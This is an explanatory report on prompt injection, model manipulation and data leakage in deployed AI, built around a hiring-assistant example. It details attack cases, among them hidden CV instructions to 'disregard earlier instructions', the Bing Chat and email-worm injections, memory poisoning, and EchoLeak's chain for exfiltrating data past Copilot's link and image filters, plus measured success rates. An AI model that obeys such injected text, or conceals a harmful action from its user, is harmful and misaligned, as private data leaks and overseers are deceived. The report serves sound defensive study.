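# Prompt Injection, Model Manipulation and Data Leakage: How Security Concerns About Deployed AI Differ from Governance Concerns

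## The parts of a deployed AI system and where each can fail

Prompt injection, model manipulation and data leakage are security problems of AI systems in everyday use. In prompt injection, text supplied to a model makes it act against the instructions of its developer or user. In model manipulation, an attacker alters the model, or the data and components that go into it, so that it behaves as the attacker wants. Data leakage occurs when private information escapes from the system, whether from the model, the documents it can search or its records of earlier conversations. These problems are the responsibility of an organisation's security team, which protects the system and its data from attackers. A governance team makes sure that people use the system fairly, openly, accountably and lawfully.

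Here, a deployed AI system means a model in real use together with its instructions, data sources, tools and users. In many such systems, the model is a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or part of a word at a time. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) also count prompts, search components, memory stores, human operators and connections to other software as parts of the system, and they argue that security risks arise from the whole assembly rather than from the model alone.

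### One CV's path through a hiring assistant

Suppose a company installs an assistant that reads CVs, scores each one against a job description, checks whether the applicant has applied before and emails recruiters about the strongest candidates. LinkedIn has a comparable system. According to Computer Weekly, a supervisor program interprets a recruiter's request and calls on other programs to search for candidates, query applicant records or write outreach messages. In the terms of *COSAiS Use Cases*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the hiring assistant is partly predictive AI, because it estimates how well a candidate will suit the job, and partly generative AI, because it writes text. It is also an agent, meaning a model that can use tools to take actions such as sending email.

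Two parts of the system, the training data and the weights, exist before any CV arrives. The training data is the collection of examples from which the model learned, much of it typically gathered from the public internet. Training turns those examples into weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output for each input. The company may have produced neither, because different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). Training may also continue after installation. Candidate recruitment is one of two worked cases in NIST's (2026) draft on securing predictive AI, and in that case the organisation updates the model after successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires. A CV submitted this year can therefore affect how the model scores other people next year.

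When an applicant uploads a PDF, software extracts its text, including any text too small or faint for a person to see. The application then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, usually comes first. Here it might tell the model to give a score from 0 to 100 and to keep other applicants' details private. The job description and the CV follow. The application also searches the company's database for the applicant and adds what it finds, perhaps an old application and an interviewer's notes. Engineers call this use of retrieved documents retrieval-augmented generation. Memory supplies whatever the system saved from earlier sessions, such as a recruiter's preference for candidates who can start in January.

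All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of text. Vassilev and colleagues observe that LLMs have no separate channels for instructions and data, and prompt injection exploits this.

Besides a score and a few sentences of explanation, the model writes requests to use tools, which are pieces of software such as the database search or the email account. Each request is text in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The software runs the search or sends the message, then adds the result to the context for the next step. An error in the request can therefore cause the software to send a mistaken email.

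A person may or may not review the assistant's output at the end of the process. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that people make all the final screening decisions at hireEZ, a recruiting-software company. An employer that lets the assistant reject low scorers automatically has no such check.

### What a threat model contains

Whether the hiring assistant is secure depends on who attacks it and with what means. Security teams write a threat model to record what they want to protect, who might attack it, and what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. NIST's glossary entry for *threat modeling* describes it as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence.

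*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that a threat model usually covers the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper is about inputs that trick a model into error, often subtly altered images, but its reason for insisting on a threat model applies just as well to CVs. Without one, nobody can properly test a claim of security. "The assistant is safe" is too vague to refute, but a single PDF could disprove the claim that "an applicant who can submit one PDF, and who cannot see the system prompt, cannot raise their own score with hidden text". Raising the score by tampering with the training data would reveal a real weakness but would not disprove that claim.

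*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a threat model for this attacker. It assumes an applicant who wants a more favourable screening result and wants human readers to notice nothing. The applicant knows that employers commonly use automated screening, but doesn't know the particular system's design, prompts or method of extracting text. The applicant fully controls the PDF, including the size, colour and position of every piece of text in it. The researchers searched 196,682 CVs from hireEZ and found hidden injected text in about 1% of them. They did not test whether it changed anyone's result, a choice that Kingery attributes to ethical concerns. Some of the people behind that 1% may not fit the threat model. One of the researchers, Tianlong Chen, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates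 without knowing that these already contained hidden text.

Assuming that an attacker knows so little is reasonable for a survey of what applicants do now, but it is too generous to a defence being evaluated. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the adversary fully knows how the defence works, because a designer cannot count on keeping the method secret. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, which still allows a small, replaceable secret such as a key. Carlini and colleagues also show why ordinary testing is a poor guide to security. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attacker can search deliberately for an input that works and needs only one.

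The applicant is only one of several possible attackers. A recruiter with a valid login can question the assistant directly, a supplier can tamper with the model before delivery, and an administrator can read the logs. Each attacker requires a separate threat model, because a measure that stops one may not stop another.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

To say what an attacker might damage, security teams generally start from three properties. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, gives definitions that come from a NIST publication:

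- Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who can see information. The assistant loses it if a recruiter in one department receives interview notes that only another department may read.
- Integrity means guarding against improper changes to information or its destruction. For LLM systems Hashemi Natanzi and Tang extend this to the correctness of the model's behaviour, its retrieved documents, its requests to tools and its memory. A score that reflects a hidden instruction rather than the applicant's experience is a failure of integrity, even if every file in the database is intact.
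- Availability means timely and reliable access. A flood of enormous CVs could slow the assistant until recruiters cannot use it, and a long chain of paid tool calls could run up a bill that forces the company to switch it off.

### How the NIST taxonomy sorts attacks

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues builds on these properties. NIST published it in March 2025 as AI 100-2 E2025 and still lists it as final. The taxonomy covers predictive and generative AI separately and classifies an attack by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when it happens.

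Attackers' goals are largely the familiar ones of disrupting availability, violating integrity or compromising privacy. Researchers in this field say "privacy" where a traditional security text would say "confidentiality", and they use it for both the exposure of training data and the theft of information about the model, such as its weights. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the owner has placed on the system. An example is a user who gets the hiring assistant to write material that its developer told it to refuse, perhaps without accessing any applicant's records.

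An attacker can have four kinds of access to a generative system. They may control some of the training data, control the model itself, send it queries, or control resources it takes in during use, such as web pages and documents. The applicant has the last kind of access because they control the CV. The recruiter using the system has query access.

An attacker's knowledge of the system can range from complete, in a white-box attack, to little or none, in a black-box attack, with gray-box attacks in between. The applicant in the hireEZ study is close to the black-box end. A former employee of the vendor who remembers how the model works but has no copy of its weights would be a gray-box attacker.

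The main division by stage is between training and deployment, though some attacks need both. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so an attacker might plant it during training and set it off months later with a phrase in a CV. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the life cycle into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, with separate stages for retrieval and memory, for prompting and for tool use. This finer division helps with repairs. NIST classifies a malicious instruction in a CV and one stored in the assistant's memory as deployment-stage attacks, but deleting the CV removes only the first.

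Under this scheme, a hidden instruction that raises an applicant's score is an integrity violation. Someone who controls a resource the system reads, but knows almost nothing about the system, carries it out at deployment.

### Where the three classes of attack fall

Prompt injection enters through the context. Model manipulation changes the model or the components around it, often before the company receives any CVs. Data can leak from almost any part of the system.

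| Part of the assistant | Who can influence it | What can go wrong | Class of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Website owners, data suppliers, applicants whose CVs feed later updates | Planted examples teach the model to favour certain CVs | Manipulation |
| Model weights | The developer, or anyone able to tamper with the model file | The model contains a backdoor, or reproduces personal details from its training data | Manipulation; leakage |
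| System prompt | The application's developer | A user gets the model to reveal confidential instructions | Leakage |
| CV text in the context | The applicant | A hidden instruction raises the score | Prompt injection |
| Retrieved documents | Past applicants, interviewers | An old CV carries an instruction into a new decision, or the search returns records the recruiter may not see | Prompt injection; leakage |
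| Memory | Anyone whose text the system saved | An instruction persists into later sessions, or one applicant's details surface in another's assessment | Prompt injection; leakage |
| Tools and output | Anyone whose text affects what the model writes | The assistant emails private records to the wrong person | Leakage, often by way of prompt injection |

The classes overlap, because an injection is often the means of a leak. For example, hidden text in a CV could direct the assistant to look up other applicants and email their records to an outside address. This is a prompt injection that results in a data leak, and it damages integrity before confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly discuss indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. In this kind of injection, someone with no direct access to the system hides instructions in material that the model reads.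 The possible damage depends on the tools the assistant can use. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises judging the impact by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. An assistant that can only print a score to a screen can do far less damage than one with an email account.

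The right defence against a leak depends on where the data was. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that stopping a model from memorising its training data does not prevent a database search from returning too much. Access controls on the database do not protect a password that a developer typed into the system prompt.

The definition of prompt injection is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. More than 90% of the injected passages that Zhang and colleagues found in CVs contained no explicit instruction, only hidden material such as lists of skills. The researchers count this as prompt injection because it is meant to influence the screening without being seen. David C describes the attack more narrowly, as data that the system treats as an instruction, and by that description a hidden list of skills looks more like ordinary CV padding. Anyone comparing figures for how common the attack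 is needs to know which definition each figure uses.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues leaves conventional attacks on the underlying platform to older security classifications, but weaknesses in that platform still matter to anyone running an AI system. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, cite a case in which problems with open-source software behind ChatGPT leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details. The taxonomy also excludes flaws that cause harm without an attacker, such as inaccuracy.

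Much of a governance team's work concerns failures of that last kind. For the hiring assistant, the team asks whether equally qualified people from different groups have a similar chance of passing the screen and whether applicants know that software is scoring them. It also asks whether someone can explain a rejection and who has the authority to correct a wrong one.

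## How prompt injection works

An instruction hidden in a CV can work because the model receives it in the same sequence of text as the developer's instructions and has to infer which parts to follow.

### From several texts to one sequence

David C illustrates the problem with a recruiting system. The developer instructs the model to assess whether a CV meets the job's requirements, and the software adds each candidate's CV after that instruction. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

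After assembling the context, the software splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a conventional model has only one embedding for each token. The word "approve" therefore enters the model as the same numbers whether the developer or the applicant wrote it.

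The model combines information from all the tokens and calculates a probability for every token that could come next:

p(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Suppose the developer's instructions take up tokens 1 to 400 and the CV takes up tokens 401 to 1,500. The model uses all 1,500 to calculate which tokens are likely to come next, and no term in the calculation records who wrote which tokens. The software picks a likely next token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

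Most current systems use special tokens to label where the system prompt, the user's message, the model's own reasoning and a tool's output begin and end. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that developers intend these labels to establish an order of authority, in which the system prompt outranks the user and a tool's output provides information but never instructions. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark. Training can teach a model to give them weight, but only the model's learned behaviour can stop a passage labelled as tool output from changing what the model does next. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore regard such labels as useful engineering but not as a hard security boundary.

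The hidden instruction can work because developers train models to follow instructions written in ordinary language, which also makes them useful. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds that the result can vary from one run to the next. A security team therefore learns little from seeing the assistant resist the CV once.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

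In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the malicious prompt into the system. For example, a recruiter might enter a message that gets the hiring assistant to ignore its developer's instructions and print its confidential system prompt. The applicant's hidden text is an indirect injection. The person using the system during an indirect injection is often a victim and may never see the injected text.

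Jailbreaking means getting a model to drop its own safety rules. Someone who gets a general-purpose chatbot to give a recipe for napalm has jailbroken it, even if no developer has built an application around the model. Willison (2024) complained that people often call this "prompt injection". His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, reserve that term for attacks on applications that join untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model.

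According to the security company Pillar Security, two widely used catalogues of attacks, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Both attacks use crafted text to change a model's behaviour, but the difference matters to a company buying protection. A product that stops recruiters from extracting offensive text may do nothing about instructions in CVs. Willison worries that developers who confuse the two will ignore prompt injection because they believe the only harm is an embarrassing answer from somebody else's model.

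An attack can combine jailbreaking with indirect injection. In 2023, the researchers who first described indirect injection found that Microsoft's Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreaking prompt, but the same kind of prompt worked when Bing Chat read it in a web page.

### From a translation trick to Bing Chat

The phrase "prompt injection" appeared on Twitter in May 2022, but it became common after Willison (2022) proposed it that September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt instead, which the model followed. Goodside then added a warning to the instructions that the text might contain tricks, but the model still produced the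 taunt.

Three days later a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People soon got it to repeat its own instructions and make threats. All of these were direct injections, and the main harm was embarrassment to the start-up.

In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the attacker is not the person typing. They tested such attacks on Bing Chat, on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and on applications they had built themselves. Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and text on that page could steer it even if the user couldn't see the text. In one test, the planted text instructed it to obtain the user's real name without raising suspicion. The chatbot made conversation about the user's work and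 then asked whether they published under their own name, although nobody had given it those tactics.

In another test, an email made an assistant with access to a mailbox and address book forward the same email to the user's contacts, so that it could spread like a computer worm. The results were weaker for code completion, where the planted text lost much of its effect inside a larger program. Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeed.

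### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. Software sends commands to many databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, so an attacker could type a username containing a command to delete a table. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the username separately, so that the database never treats the username as a command.

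In 2022 Willison hoped that language models would get the same remedy, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had both inputs, and that text in the data input could still take control of it. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to his post saying that the idea would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the existing design of language models.

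David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection has become dangerous, because engineers who know SQL injection expect an equally complete fix. A database already distinguishes commands from stored values, so a parameterised query can enforce that distinction. He argues that a language model only ever predicts the next token, so filters, special training and labels for untrusted text all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Developers had known about SQL injection since the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had begun using databases, and it took a decade of breaches to make safe methods the default.

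He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The applicant cannot search the employer's records or send messages from its email account, but the assistant can, so the applicant tries to make the assistant do it.

An ordinary confused deputy can usually be fixed. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser. The assistant waited for a click before running certain built-in tasks, but it did not check that the click came from a person. Researchers at Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's email. Checking where the click came from would fix this fault. No comparable check exists for a sentence in a CV, because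 the assistant is meant to read sentences and respond to them. David C concludes that organisations must manage prompt injection as a continuing risk, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

### Can a model learn the boundary?

Language models learn many distinctions that nobody built into them, such as the difference between French and Spanish. David C therefore needs more than the absence of a built-in boundary to conclude that models may never have a dependable one. Predicting the next token well can require a model to keep track of who is speaking. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can learn to do so reliably when someone is trying to mislead it.

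Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions of different rank (*IH-Challenge*, 2026). Its average score for obeying the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, some of which differed from the training material or used human attackers. A model can evidently learn something about rank. However, the remaining 6% is an average over chosen tests, and an attacker would look for the cases where the model still fails.

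Ye and colleagues placed each passage of ordinary web text under five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity which label a passage had. Because the words were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label.

Next they took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. The probe still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, depending on which of four models they examined. The models' internal activity depended far more on how the text sounded than on its label. The probe's results also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe gave the lowest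 probability that the command came from a user, and 70% when it gave the highest.

Ye and colleagues infer that current models resist injection mainly by recognising attacks like those in their training, rather than by tracking where text came from. That would explain why a model can score well on a benchmark and then fail against new wording. But the models they probed had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent speakers differently.

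Developers can also build a kind of boundary into the model. Zverev and colleagues changed how tokens become embeddings. An instruction token keeps its usual embedding, E(x), while the same token in data becomes R·E(x), where R is a fixed rotation that turns each pair of numbers in the embedding by 90 degrees. The word "approve" is therefore represented differently in a system prompt than in a CV, from the first layer onward. An attacker cannot undo the rotation by writing different text, because the surrounding software decides which input counts as data.

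The researchers fine-tuned several models with this change without giving them examples of attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction section or the data section and checked whether the model carried it out only when it appeared in the instruction section. Scores rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary models that already used labels. On two sets of indirect attacks, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% and from 45.6% to 28.1%. Developers can thus add the built-in distinction between instructions and data that the usual design lacks. The improved models still followed more than a quarter of the injections in the harder set, so a model given a clear signal does not always act on it.

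*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no mechanism working only within a model's shared representations of trusted and untrusted text can guarantee perfect prevention of prompt injection. Suppose someone has to guess from the model's internal representation of a passage whether its source was trusted. The lowest possible error rate depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the representations of trusted and untrusted text, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If both kinds of text are equally common, the standard formula for this error rate is (1 − TV)/2, so a distance of 0.98 leaves an error of 1%. Any overlap leaves some error, though it can be very small. The proof does not cover designs that enforce separation.

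Even a small average error may be too large when a model learns to separate instructions from data. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that this learned separation is probabilistic, and that an attacker can use software to search for wording that defeats it. Carlini and colleagues illustrated this difficulty with a fault on one input in a billion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists the separation of instructions from data as an open problem, to be solved "if attainable".

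Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not fully solve prompt injection. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* argues that a model can act on data only if the data can influence its output. A hiring assistant that ignored every instruction in a CV would still have to decide whether to believe the CV's claims. Separation would also let through the hidden lists of skills that Zhang and colleagues found in real CVs, because the lists are data.

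The lack of a boundary therefore does not prove that a model could never learn one. David C is inconsistent on this point. He writes that the risk "can't be mitigated", but elsewhere says only that there is "a good chance" it will never be mitigated the way SQL injection was. The experiments support the more cautious claim. Training and redesign both reduce the confusion, but none of these studies produced a model that an employer could safely leave unsupervised with hostile text and unrestricted tools.

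### Why agents raise the stakes

An injected instruction that would only spoil a chatbot's answer can make an agent send an email or change a record. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the danger in terms of sources and sinks, which security engineers already use to trace how untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation. The attacker needs a way to influence the system (a source) and a capability that becomes harmful in the wrong circumstances (a sink). For the hiring assistant, a CV is a source and access to the email account is a sink.

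Willison applies the same thinking to data theft. He warns against giving one agent the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, look up confidential data and send it out. His example is GitHub's connector for AI agents, which had all three because it could read public reports that anyone might file, open private code repositories and publish proposed changes. Users who connect tools from different suppliers can create the same combination without noticing, and a compromised tool can itself feed injected text to the agent.

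*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of an email agent. A stranger's message tells the agent to collect sensitive emails and forward them. The attack fails if the agent reads only mail from trusted senders, cannot open the sensitive messages, or can write only to approved addresses. Each restriction also makes the agent less useful, since people want an email assistant largely to handle messages from strangers.

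Willison's test doesn't cover every kind of prompt injection. A hiring assistant that can only display a score to a recruiter would pass because it has no way to send data out. But hidden text could still move an unqualified applicant to the top of the list. The score is the sink for that attack, at least if the recruiter relies on it.

### Instructions that stay in memory

An attacker who gets text into an agent's saved notes can affect tasks the agent starts long after the original document is gone. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

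In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that a prompt injection can persist between sessions. They used a chat application that could save notes, and injected text caused the model to save part of the attack as a note. After the researchers reset the application, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the previous conversation from memory. This brought the saved text back into the context, and the model followed the attacker's instructions again. The payload only made the assistant talk like a pirate, but the same method could have delivered a harmful one.

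In February 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document could plant false long-term memories in Google's Gemini assistant. Google rated the risk as low because the attack worked only if the user interacted with the assistant, and because Gemini notifies users when it updates its memory.

A poisoned memory can look like an ordinary note rather than a command. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent may keep relying on a false premise indefinitely, and that stored text can spread from one agent to another. If a CV caused the hiring assistant to save a note that recruiters prefer graduates of a particular college, later applicants from other colleges would lose out for no visible reason. The security team would have to find the note and work out which decisions it had affected.

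### EchoLeak, an attack by email

The best-documented case in a widely used product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract confidential information from Copilot by sending one email (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Reddy and Gujral (2025) later analysed the case in *EchoLeak*. They assume that the attacker has no account at the organisation and cannot question Copilot, and that the employee uses it for normal work.

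The attacker's email contained instructions worded as if for the person receiving it, and it never mentioned AI. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the email passed as ordinary business correspondence. It stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject and Copilot's search retrieved it. The researchers had written the email to match many common workplace questions, which made retrieval more likely.

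Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Anything in its context was at risk, including the earlier conversation. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because an email from outside the organisation had led the model to use information from inside it. He compares the model to a privileged program acting for an unprivileged one, which is essentially David C's confused deputy.

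Copilot could not send email on the attacker's behalf, so the researchers used its answer to extract confidential information. The injected instructions made Copilot include an image whose web address contained that information. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it would send the address to the attacker's server. Two further safeguards should have prevented this. One removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in an alternative format. The other stopped the browser from loading images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything.

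Aim Labs reported the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on June 11, under the reference CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks and that customers needed to do nothing. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that remove certain links and images from incoming external content, and reported options to restrict Copilot's outside communication. Such changes close routes into and out of the system, but they do not enable the underlying model to reliably identify the source of its instructions.

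Researchers proved that EchoLeak worked on a live commercial product, but it has no known victims, so Reddy and Gujral's description of it as the first real-world attack of its kind needs some qualification. Willison (2025) considered it an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. It was new in that it needed no click and got past several safeguards in succession. Aim Security also sold protection against such attacks, which gave it a commercial reason to stress their importance, but Microsoft's fix shows that the flaw was real.

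INCIBE lists EchoLeak under "command injection", a category from conventional software security. That label suggests a program failed to clean its input properly, but the email contained nothing obviously improper, and a person could have read it as a colleague's request.

### Attacks that resemble social engineering

OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks on its agents increasingly resemble social engineering, the methods that fraudsters use to manipulate people. Early attackers could put a direct instruction in a Wikipedia article, and a model visiting the page would often follow it. Attackers turned to social engineering as models became more resistant to such instructions.

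OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers devised in 2025 to attack ChatGPT. It looks like a friendly follow-up about a company restructuring. Its list of routine tasks includes an instruction to send an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system, along with a statement that the assistant already has permission. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails about new employees. That figure comes from one email and one request, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general.

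A message like this contains little information that a filter can use to detect an attack. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. Whether the compliance system is genuine depends on how the company operates, which can't be determined from the email alone.

OpenAI likens an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so a sensible employer limits the size of refunds and flags suspicious requests rather than relying on the worker to detect every lie. Similarly, a company using an AI hiring assistant would assume that a prompt injection in some CV will eventually succeed, and restrict which records the assistant can open and where it can send them.

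The comparison with people has limits, because a model may comply for reasons that would not sway a person. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues gave models harmful requests accompanied by text that imitated the models' own reasoning. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When the researchers rephrased the arguments so that they no longer sounded like the model, success fell from 61% to 10%. A customer-service worker might believe a stranger's story but would be unlikely to mistake the stranger's words for their own thoughts. Staff training on fraud may therefore help a company anticipate some attacks on its assistant, but a recruiter who finds nothing persuasive in a CV cannot conclude that it won't affect the model.

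## How often prompt injection succeeds and which defences reduce it

An attack success rate is usually the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches their goal. Some publications instead count the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure, and the two can be far apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July report on tests of that model, contains both. On a coding test, attackers succeeded in 0.56% of attempts but succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (33%), because they had 200 attempts at each.

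### From one attempt to many

If every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and no attempt affects another, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, built a benchmark of indirect prompt injections with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. The version in the July card has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks meant to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or spend money. A single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.998^15, or 3.0%, but Anthropic reports 2.0%. Rounding can explain at most part of the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

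The formula overestimates the success rate by more when a model is easier to attack. Single attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which would imply 38% after 15 attempts, but the reported figure is 20.0%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that earlier model on a Gray Swan test, where 4.7% of single attempts succeeded, as did 33.6% of attackers with ten attempts and 63% of those with 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100.

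Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose no attack can break nine out of ten scenarios, but attacks on the tenth work half the time. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula gives 54% after 15 attempts. The actual rate would be about 10%, because the attacker would almost always break the tenth scenario but none of the others. Once the weak scenarios have been broken, further attempts raise the success rate very little.

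Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who studies each failure and rewrites the attack may have a better chance on the fifteenth attempt than on the first, and the formula's estimate would then be too low. The number of attempts also depends on the system. An applicant may be able to submit only one CV for a job, whereas an attacker with a malicious web page gets a new attempt with every agent that reads it.

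A defence that stops every attack in a test may still fail occasionally. In July Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. With the company's strongest safeguards, called auto mode, no attack succeeded. If attackers could break a fraction q of all such scenarios within ten attempts, the chance of finding none among 129 would be (1 − q)^129, which drops to 5% when q is about 2.3%. The test therefore gives reasonable confidence that similar attackers would break fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios in ten attempts.

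Counting all 1,290 attempts as independent would lower the limit to 0.23%, but ten attempts at one scenario provide less information than one attempt at each of ten scenarios. The test also does not show what would happen on a hundredth attempt, on an unfamiliar kind of web page, or against an attacker who has studied auto mode.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a large public test, run as a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

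In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The participant's text, placed in a marketing message in the inbox, has to make the assistant mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also judged whether the agent's final answer revealed the attack to the user. If it did, the attack did not count as a success.

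This second condition makes the headline rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those attacks were also concealed. For Opus 4.5 the concealed share was only about 24%, so its headline rate of 0.5% corresponds to harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The rates of harmful action are more relevant to a company worried about leaked records, because noticing a leak afterwards does not undo it.

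Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while most real attackers would have to guess. However, the contest did not cover attacks spread over several exchanges. Successes against each model also rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end, so the results give no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

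A model's resistance to prompt injection depended more on its developer than on its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success rates was weak and not statistically significant.

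The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model can therefore look very safe in a test if the attacks were developed against weaker ones.

### How the rate changes with the task and the safeguards

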